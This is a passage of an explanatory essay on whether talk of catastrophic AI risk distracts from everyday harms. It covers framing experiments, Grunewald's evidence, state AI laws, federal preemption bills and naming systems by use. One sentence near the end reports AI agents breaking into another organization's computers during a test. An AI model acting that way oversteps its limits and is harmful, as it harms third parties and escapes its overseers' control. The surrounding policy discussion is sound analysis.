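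Participants in three groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways:

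- *Capability* was how likely they thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the outcome.
- *Likelihood* was how probable the outcome was within ten years.
- *Impact* was how significant it would be if it happened.

The first experiment asked only about capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that this question mixed likelihood and impact together, so they asked about those two separately in the second experiment and used all three measures in the third. The three scores can differ widely. For example, someone might think that AI could conceivably wipe out humanity, that it almost certainly won't by 2034, and that nothing would matter more if it did. That person would give a middling score for capability, a very low one for likelihood and the highest for impact.

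The table gives the effects of the existential-risk headlines, with adjusted p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had 69 hypotheses, so even if none were true, about three would pass the usual 5% test by luck. The adjustment raises the p-values to allow for this. (A value of 0.00 means less than 0.005.)

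| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks (1 to 5) | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability, existential risks (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability, immediate risks (1 to 5) | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
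| Impact, immediate risks (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, which shows that participants took in what they read. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers in the last four rows would be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05.

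P-values of 0.051 and 0.049 are practically the same evidence, so the near miss would be a poor reason to dismiss the result. Study 3 gives a better reason, because its estimate was slightly positive and its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. A fall of 0.42 is well outside that range.

The two estimates differ by more than chance alone would usually produce. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and all participants in that study rated one statement about each kind of risk, whereas those in Study 3 rated several. Either difference could have contributed to the gap. The −0.42 may also have been the most extreme of many estimates.

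The article's title says that existential-risk narratives "do not distract", but its results section more cautiously reports no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes is similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

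A weakness of the design as a test of distraction is that people could rate both kinds of risk 9 out of 10 without having to prioritize one over the other. Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings, which do force a choice, but they based their article's conclusion on the ratings.

They also report that participants in every group considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, and AI more capable of causing them. Participants rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. These ratings may have changed since 2024. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

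### Wording and content

A newer experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), compared wording and content. The researchers gave 718 Americans seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. Half read versions with human-like language, such as that nobody understands how the models "think", while the other half read versions that used phrases like "the mechanisms behind them" instead. Another 97 people read unedited articles about the dangers of AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons.

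Participants answered questions before and after reading, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another and can therefore provide evidence that a change had little or no effect. The evidence favored no difference between human-like and plain language for 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive for the other, which was whether AI could match teachers.

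The articles about danger had a much clearer effect. Readers came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times as likely if views had changed as if they hadn't. Readers also lost confidence in safety testing, though this finding is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. Surprisingly, the evidence on whether the articles made people worry more about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

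With about 360 people in each group, the wording experiment could reliably detect differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it could have missed smaller ones. Hou and colleagues add that repeated exposure might have effects that a single session doesn't. Still, two earlier studies they cite also found no overall effect of human-like or trust-related language on how people judged AI products. One of them described the AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable".

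Content can also change support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. According to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), Heinrich and Witko found in 2024 that presenting AI as a threat to jobs increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In both studies, people received new arguments or facts as well as different vocabulary.

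The best evidence that a single word can change a policy preference comes from outside AI. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which people read about crime as either a "virus" infecting a city or a "beast" preying on it. Those who read "virus" were more inclined to favor rehabilitation over punishment. Each metaphor suggests a remedy, since people treat a virus and hunt a beast. Unlike "general-purpose", which suggests no remedy, "frontier" might work similarly if it makes people think of explorers who shouldn't be held back, as some of its critics fear.

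### The labels nobody seems to have tested

No published experiment appears to have tested whether calling the technology "frontier AI", "foundation model", "generative AI" or "superintelligence" changes support for regulation. Existing surveys would be easy to adapt for this purpose. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country study that asked people how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", then had them rate laws with different features. The researchers varied the design of the law but not the name of the technology. Even the less popular designs scored above the midpoint of the scale.

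The only evidence so far on the label "Super Intelligence" consists of predictions and a poll about which name people prefer. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, expects the word "super" to worry people more than "artificial" does, according to eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026). *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) reports a YouGov poll in which 53% of respondents thought "artificial intelligence" was the better term and 9% preferred "super intelligence". The poll is better evidence of public taste than the vote on Truth Social, but people can dislike a name without changing their view of the technology.

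Changes in a poll's wording over time are weak evidence too. Roser notes that the Pew Research Center asked Americans about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and now asks about "artificial intelligence (AI)". People more concerned than excited outnumbered those more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021, and now do so by more than five to one. The shorter name probably explains little of this change, since Chris's evaluators got similar ratings whether they were called a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". The 2021 question also began with a harmless-sounding definition that mentioned recognizing speech and pictures, and ChatGPT came out between the two polls.

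A proper test would need many participants, because the effect of a label is probably small. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference to be detected, in standard deviations. The other numbers give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a difference of 0.1, n is about 1,570, so comparing six labels would take more than 9,000 people. With 44 people per group, roughly the number in each version of Chris's story, an experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 or more.

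The researchers would also have to keep the technology constant. If people support rules for "frontier AI" more than rules for "generative AI", they may be responding sensibly to the first term's meaning, since it refers to more powerful models, rather than to its sound. To separate these effects, some groups could see only a label, while others also read a description of the model that was the same for every label. If the gap in support disappeared among the groups that read the description, that would suggest the label had mattered mainly by supplying information.

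### From a survey to an agenda

The participants in most of these experiments had signed up to answer surveys for money. Roser left polls of such people out of a comparison of American attitudes because the results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in a Pew survey of randomly recruited people.

The problem is less serious for experiments, because they randomly assign people from the same pool to read different things. A headline's effect can therefore be real even if the participants are unusual, though it might be larger or smaller in the general population. The problem is more serious for Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms, because it describes the level of concern rather than a difference between groups.

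Another limit is that participants read five headlines or a few pages and answered questions in the same session. People who follow the news may see hundreds of stories about AI in a year, from sources that contradict one another. A single session can't show whether the effect of each story fades within days or many small effects add up.

These studies also measured opinions, which affect policy only indirectly. A voter can worry about both bioweapons and biased hiring software, but a legislative committee with time for one AI bill has to choose, and so does an institute with a fixed number of staff. Their choice depends on lobbyists and expert advisers as well as voters. Catastrophic risks could therefore displace everyday harms from the agenda even if the public remained just as concerned about those harms. Conversely, headlines could distract the public without affecting officials who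 had already drafted their bill.

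## Whether catastrophic-risk policy has displaced policy on everyday harms

Since 2023, critics have argued that talk of AI catastrophe takes attention and money away from the harms AI is already causing. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with news headlines found no consistent sign of this in public opinion, but the shift could still have happened in legislatures and government offices. American states have now passed enough laws on both catastrophic risks and existing harms to allow a rough check.

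### A causal claim in three steps

The distraction hypothesis spread in mid-2023, soon after leading researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That June, the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial compared the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" that hides the real issues (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

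In August, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that AI tools were already contributing to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography. They wanted policymakers to rely on research on these harms rather than on papers from AI companies' laboratories. In October, Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

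Buolamwini's version is the easiest to test because it specifies what moves. It depends on three steps:

1. Legislators and funders have limited time and money.
2. What they give to catastrophic risk comes out of what they would have given to everyday harms.
3. Catastrophic risk usually wins, because extinction sounds more urgent than an unfair loan decision.

The first step is plainly true, but the second may not be. Suppose a committee spends 10 hours a year on AI, all of it on everyday harms, and then decides in response to extinction warnings to spend 4 hours on catastrophic risk. If its total stays at 10 hours, everyday harms lose 4. If the warnings also lead it to raise the total to 20 hours by spending less time on highways, everyday harms get 16 hours, a gain of 6. Catastrophic risk gets 4 hours in both cases, so counting the hearings on it can't show whether they displaced work on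 everyday harms.

Four researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 suggested that the third step might work because people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focusing on one thing. That seems right, but the one thing could be AI in general, in which case everyday harms would get more attention too.

### Whether the warnings help the companies

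The *Nature* editorial also claims that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. This is separate from the claim about displacement, because the warnings could help the companies even if they took no attention away from everyday harms.

The claim about investment is plausible, because warning that a product could cause a catastrophe also makes it sound powerful. The claim about regulation fits the record poorly, because such warnings led to California's SB 1047 and then to three state laws, all of which include duties for the companies that make the most capable models.

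Some executives also found it useful to argue that talk of catastrophic risk draws attention away from more immediate problems. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges". Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the extinction debate a distraction.

Washington's response to a new round of industry warnings in September 2026 doesn't fit the editorial's account either, because the politicians who argued against regulation were the ones who didn't believe the warnings. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the concerns were overstated and that companies could "self-police", while President Trump called the issue a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

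### Replies to the distraction argument

Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks the *Nature* editorial overlooks a basic principle of risk management, which he calls "Big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

The main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at around 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a much stricter limit based on commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. A 1-in-10-million chance of killing all 8 billion people would mean 800 expected deaths, about as many as in several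 airliner crashes.

Price anticipates the objection that this principle would forbid almost anything for which someone could imagine a terrible enough outcome, however improbable. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Price also argues that the burden of proof is heavier for those who want to set the risk aside, who must be extremely confident because being wrong would be so harmful.

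This is a good answer to the editorial's dismissal of the warnings as "fearmongering", but not to the complaint about resources. Even when a risk deserves serious attention, working on it can take staff away from other work. Price sensibly recommends a "joined-up approach" to both kinds of risk, but governments may not adopt one.

In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends "anticipatory ethics", which means trying to identify a technology's problems before they arrive. Lazar argues that attention is not zero-sum, because it depends partly on how skillful advocates are, and that only evidence can show whether one cause helps or hurts another. One of the essay's examples is bias, now an everyday harm. Researchers warned early that machine-learning programs could discriminate, and Lazar thinks their warnings made the harm smaller than it might have been.

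Lazar also argues that people who forecast catastrophe consider only the worst outcomes, and so offer little guidance for the more likely futures in which humanity survives but society changes a great deal. His complaint is about neglect, and it could be correct even if nobody had diverted money from research on bias.

Another reply is that concern about one AI risk may increase concern about others, because people who learn that a technology can fail badly in one way may trust it less overall. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and well-known skeptic of AI hype, publicly admitted in 2025 that he had been wrong about whether attention to catastrophic risks distracts from everyday harms. He thought it had distracted neither individuals nor the advocacy groups that influence policy. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics groups had often benefited from each other's work since President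 Biden's 2023 executive order, though they had generally refused to cooperate.

### Grunewald's five kinds of evidence

Erich Grunewald made the first serious attempt to test the hypothesis in late 2023. Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to the people worried about existential risk, complained that both sides had asserted their views without looking at any data. The study used five kinds of evidence.

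President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress had also introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. However, Grunewald counted the Bletchley summit as some evidence that concern about existential risk distracts from everyday harms, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

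Using Google search data from January 2022 onward, Grunewald estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, people and organizations, after adjusting for interest in AI in general. The table shows the four estimates whose 95% intervals exclude zero, plus the estimate for algorithmic bias. Each estimate is the change in interest, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation rise in searches about existential risk.

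| Search topic | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 |

Prominent critics such as Bender, Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of coverage of AI extinction risk in spring 2023 than before it.

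In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $114,000 a year under its 2021 grant. The foundation's support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $330,000 to $550,000 a year.

In environmentalism, people who worry about extreme climate change don't seem to have stopped others from working on air pollution. Grunewald was unsure how much this proved, because many critics of AI care about present harms but dismiss future ones, and few environmentalists do the same.

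Grunewald concluded that the evidence gave "some reason to think" that attention to existential risk had not reduced attention to current harms so far, but considered each strand of evidence weak on its own. Grunewald also acknowledged that the statistical model behind the search estimates is inaccurate, because other factors probably influence several topics at once, and that foundations may take months to change their priorities. The copyright estimate is particularly hard to interpret because most people who search for "copyright" aren't thinking about AI. Searches for the term also rose by 1.3 standard deviations after extinction became a big story.

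The search results are more evenly balanced than the conclusion suggests, with two clear estimates in each direction. Searches and followers also measure public interest, whereas Buolamwini was worried about legislators. The policy evidence is more relevant, but introducing a bill takes a member of Congress very little effort. The funding figures are the most persuasive, although they cover only a few organizations and end within months of the extinction statement.

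Grunewald later came to think that the question was unimportant and that people should argue about the size of the risks instead, since those who agreed on that would mostly agree on how to divide attention. This is probably true of researchers, but legislators have to set priorities while the disagreement continues. By 2026 there was a much longer record of what they had done.

### Laws of both kinds in 2025 and 2026

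The three states with laws on frontier models have also passed laws on everyday harms, often within months.

| State | Frontier law | Some laws and rules on everyday harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, signed September 2025 | Companion chatbots (signed October 2025); automated decisions (from January 2027) |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | Companion chatbots (in force November 2025) |
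| Illinois | SB 315, signed July 2026 | Therapy by AI (August 2025); AI in employment (in force January 2026) |
| Colorado | None | Automated decisions and chatbots (both passed in 2026) |

California's SB 243 regulates *companion chatbots*, which act as a friend or partner. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Illinois forbids companies from offering therapy by AI. It has also amended its Human Rights Act to cover discrimination through employers' use of AI, and AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, lists the amendment as in effect since the start of 2026.

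Other states have acted on everyday harms. Since October 2026, Connecticut has required employers that give legal notice of mass layoffs to disclose whether AI was involved, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). Many states have outlawed sexual deepfakes of real people. Congress did the same in the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which passed the House 409 to 2 and requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

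This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the distraction hypothesis, in which frontier laws leave no room for others. It is weaker evidence against a mild form, in which they only reduce the number of others. California and New York generally regulate more than other states, so they might have passed even more laws on everyday harms if nobody had raised extinction risk. A proper study, which nobody seems to have done, would involve tracking all the AI bills in many states, including those that died in committee, and checking whether everyday-harm bills did worse in years when legislators were also considering a frontier bill.

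California allows a small version of that comparison because the same governor decided on several bills of each kind. In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, but signed several bills on deepfakes and other uses of generative AI. In autumn 2025 he signed SB 53, another catastrophic-risk bill, and a bill on companion chatbots. He vetoed a bill limiting employers' use of automated systems to discipline and fire workers, and a stricter bill on children's use of chatbots. If the two kinds of bill competed for his approval, those on everyday harms should have done well in 2024 and badly in 2025, but he signed bills of both kinds in 2025.

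Newsom raised similar objections to bills on different subjects. He said the employment bill, like SB 1047, was too broad, because it required businesses to give notice even when they used harmless tools. In both years, the bills that survived had narrower duties or a more popular purpose.

### Colorado, with no frontier law to blame

Colorado is the best test of what weakens a law on everyday harms, because the state had no competing frontier law. Its AI Act of 2024, the most ambitious state law on discrimination by automated systems, required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters.

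The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it in 2025. That December, President Trump criticized it in an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued in April 2026, and Mills reports that the suit led to a suspension of enforcement. On May 14 Colorado repealed the act and replaced it with SB 26-189, as the title of LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026) suggests.

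The new law regulates "automated decision-making technology" (ADMT) and avoids the term "AI". PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from the technology to its real-world outcomes. That overstates the change somewhat, since the old act was also about consequential decisions.

According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the new definition covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output used to "make, guide or assist" such a decision. A spreadsheet formula could qualify. Despite this broad definition, Zweifel-Keegan calls the law narrower than its predecessor. Most of the duties the article describes are to tell people that a system is in use, explain a bad outcome and let them correct wrong data. The new name made the law sound more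 modest, but legislators could have cut the duties without changing the name.

The argument over SB 26-189 continued after it passed. Colorado's Department of Law drafted rules for it and for the state's new chatbot law in a single proceeding, with a hearing on October 26. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties, and for a narrower test of when a system influences a decision (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The privacy organization EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay together asked for stronger rules under both laws. In late November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected the new duties to begin on January 1, 2027.

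Business opposition, a lawsuit and pressure from the federal government adequately explain Colorado's retreat, and none of them depended on arguments about extinction. Staff time was limited, but at the rulemaking stage the law on automated decisions shared it with the law on chatbots, which also addresses everyday harms.

The number of businesses affected probably matters too. A frontier law affects only a handful of companies, while a law on hiring or lending software puts duties on thousands of employers, banks and landlords. The Chamber says it represents the interests of more than three million businesses.

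This suggests a subtler way displacement could happen. A legislator who wants credit for "doing something about AI" may prefer the bill with fewer opponents and then feel less need to support the harder one. Newsom's 2025 record fits this explanation, because the employment bill was the one that would have affected most businesses. His record fits equally well if he disliked the employment bill on its merits.

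The contrast between catastrophic-risk and everyday-harm policy also looks too simple because some everyday-harm bills fare much better than others. Laws protecting children and victims of sexual deepfakes pass easily, often with both parties' support, while laws against biased decisions face business opposition and have become part of a partisan argument about diversity and "woke AI". Trump's December 2025 order reflects this difference, since it called for a federal law to override state AI rules but exempted those on child safety.

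### Preemption

Catastrophic-risk policy is most likely to displace protections against everyday harms through federal *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. This has little to do with how much attention each kind of harm receives. A member of Congress could offer safety advocates national rules for frontier models if they accept limits on state laws, including laws unrelated to frontier models.

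Early attempts at preemption didn't include a bargain of this kind. In 2025 House Republicans proposed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. The proposal threatened both frontier bills and hiring laws, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were seeking support for similar language that November.

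By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a 269-page draft bill that would require audits of leading developers twice a year in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws on AI development. It drew objections from people on both sides of the debate over whether catastrophic risk distracts from everyday harms. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported opposition from unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group objected because the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

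In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would set uniform standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Roll Call reported in September that the Obernolte and Trahan measure would still override state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats.

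The effect on everyday harms would depend on what "development" means.

| State rule | Is it about AI development? |
|---|---|
| A frontier developer must publish a safety framework | Yes |
| A company must test a hiring tool for bias before selling it | Probably |
| A chatbot operator must have a procedure for suicidal users | Arguable |
| An employer must explain why software rejected an applicant | Probably not |
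| Nobody may publish sexual deepfakes of a real person | No |

On this reading, the bill would block the states' own frontier laws first and leave the protections closest to ordinary people mostly in place. The *Tech Times* headline that the bill freezes "state consumer protections" is therefore too broad. But the second row matters a great deal to people who study discrimination, because bias is often easier to fix in the software than at each employer.

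A bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating might go further. It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. The senators had published no text by mid-September, so no one outside the talks could say which state laws it would override.

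Congress appears not to have passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and New York, Illinois, Colorado and California were all preparing for new rules to take effect on January 1. If Congress does pass one, catastrophic-risk policy could directly displace other protections, because a single clause could suspend a dozen state laws. Supporters of the clause would mostly be trying to spare companies from following different rules in different states, and the frontier provisions would help them win votes for it.

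### Passing together and falling together

Policies on catastrophic risks and everyday harms have sometimes been withdrawn together. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had provisions on both dangerous models and bias. Two months later, NIST removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from a list of skills it wanted from its partners. An official who dislikes AI regulation in general has no reason to spare either kind.

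In the clearest example of direct competition for time, an everyday harm took priority over catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. Stan reports that Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, canceled a committee session on AI before the August 2026 recess, saying that child safety legislation should come first. This was one decision by one senator, but it does show that committee time is limited.

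### The reverse worry

Some people who fear catastrophe make a similar complaint, that attention to bias, or the political reaction against it, has made the work they care about harder. They say Republican officials came to associate the word "safety" with censorship and diversity programs, and then stopped listening to anyone who used it. Howard Lutnick's complaint about censorship when he renamed the US AI Safety Institute gives this some support. But the renamed center kept its tests on weapons and cyberattacks, so the association seems to have discredited the word "safety" more than it hindered the work.

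Severe risks have been most neglected in federal law. Congress has made it a crime to publish a sexual deepfake but has not required developers to check whether their models can help make a pathogen. Several bills would change this. Besides the Obernolte and Trahan measure, Roll Call describes one from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control. Another, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require a "kill switch" in powerful frontier models. None had enough support for a vote in September.

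Attention to everyday harms explains little of this. The president and the Speaker opposed new restrictions, Republicans wanted industry to take the lead, the parties disagreed about preemption, and the Senate had little time before the midterm elections. Cruz's canceled session is the only clear case where one subject delayed the other.

Neglecting everyday harms and neglecting catastrophic risks have different consequences. If a state takes three years too long to regulate tenant-screening software, many people will lose homes they should have had, but legislators can see this happening and respond. A catastrophe may give no such warning, and Price's principle implies acting on it earlier and on less evidence. That supports passing some frontier law soon, but not freezing protections against everyday harms in exchange.

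Severe risks are also less hypothetical than they were when *Nature* published its editorial. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another organization's computers during a test. A policy limited to harms that had already happened would not have covered runaway agents before then, and it would barely cover engineered pathogens now.

### Naming systems by use and harm

In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (2025), Kara Williams of EPIC and Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America propose a different way to write AI laws. They regard "AI" as a marketing term that lumps together technologies with different dangers, and they would call the whole group "automated systems". They argue that the vague name helps companies because it makes a modest bill about one product look like a vote on technological progress, including the hope of curing cancer.

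They divide automated systems into three families: generative AI, systems that make decisions or recommendations, and systems that identify people from their bodies, such as face recognition. They list more than twenty kinds within these families, from companion chatbots to software that sets rents. They argue that legislators should then specify a type of technology, a setting or an ongoing harm. Their examples of such laws are criminalizing intimate deepfakes made without consent, requiring developers to test decision systems for accuracy and bias before use or sale, and banning chatbots from conducting therapy.

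The families overlap because they sort systems by different criteria, namely output, use and kind of data. For example, a program that matches faces to decide whom a store should turn away belongs to two families. The overlap causes few problems if each law names a specific use, as the paper recommends.

Software that scores rental applicants, like the hiring classifier, can fall outside the terms "frontier AI", "foundation model" and "generative AI". "Tenant-screening system" describes it exactly, whether the score comes from a language model or a simple formula.

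Colorado's new law and California's new rules on automated decisions both regulate by use, and both cover housing. The table below, which follows Zweifel-Keegan's account, compares how they apply to a landlord above California's size thresholds, except where noted.

| How the landlord uses the score | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| An employee rejects everyone below 600 without looking further | Covered | Covered |
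| An employee understands the score, reviews the whole application and can overrule it | Not covered | Covered if the score still affects the outcome |
| As in the first row, but the landlord has $5 million in revenue and 2,000 applicants a year | Not covered | Covered |
| The software only sorts applications by date | Not covered | Not covered |

(The third row assumes that the landlord doesn't make most of its money by selling personal data, which would bring it under California's rules.)

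Defining a law's scope by how software is used is an improvement because it avoids disputes over whether the software is "really" AI. But it opens disputes over how much the software contributes to a decision compared with a person. California's test is whether the software substantially replaces human judgment, and Colorado's is whether it "materially influences" the decision. A landlord's lawyer could contest either, and the Chamber is already trying to narrow Colorado's version.

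Applicants' rights also differ between states. California generally requires the landlord to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. Colorado lets a rejected applicant correct a wrong address or income figure, but not the score itself. Calling the software a "tenant-screening system" can't settle which of these rights an applicant should get.

Regulating AI by listing its uses works less well for general models. Tenant-screening software might run on a leading language model that could also guide a novice through making a pathogen, and a list based on current uses would leave that out. Legislators could instead name the harm and write a rule for any model able to give such help, whatever its customers use it for. They would then need a way to find out what a model can do, preferably before its release.
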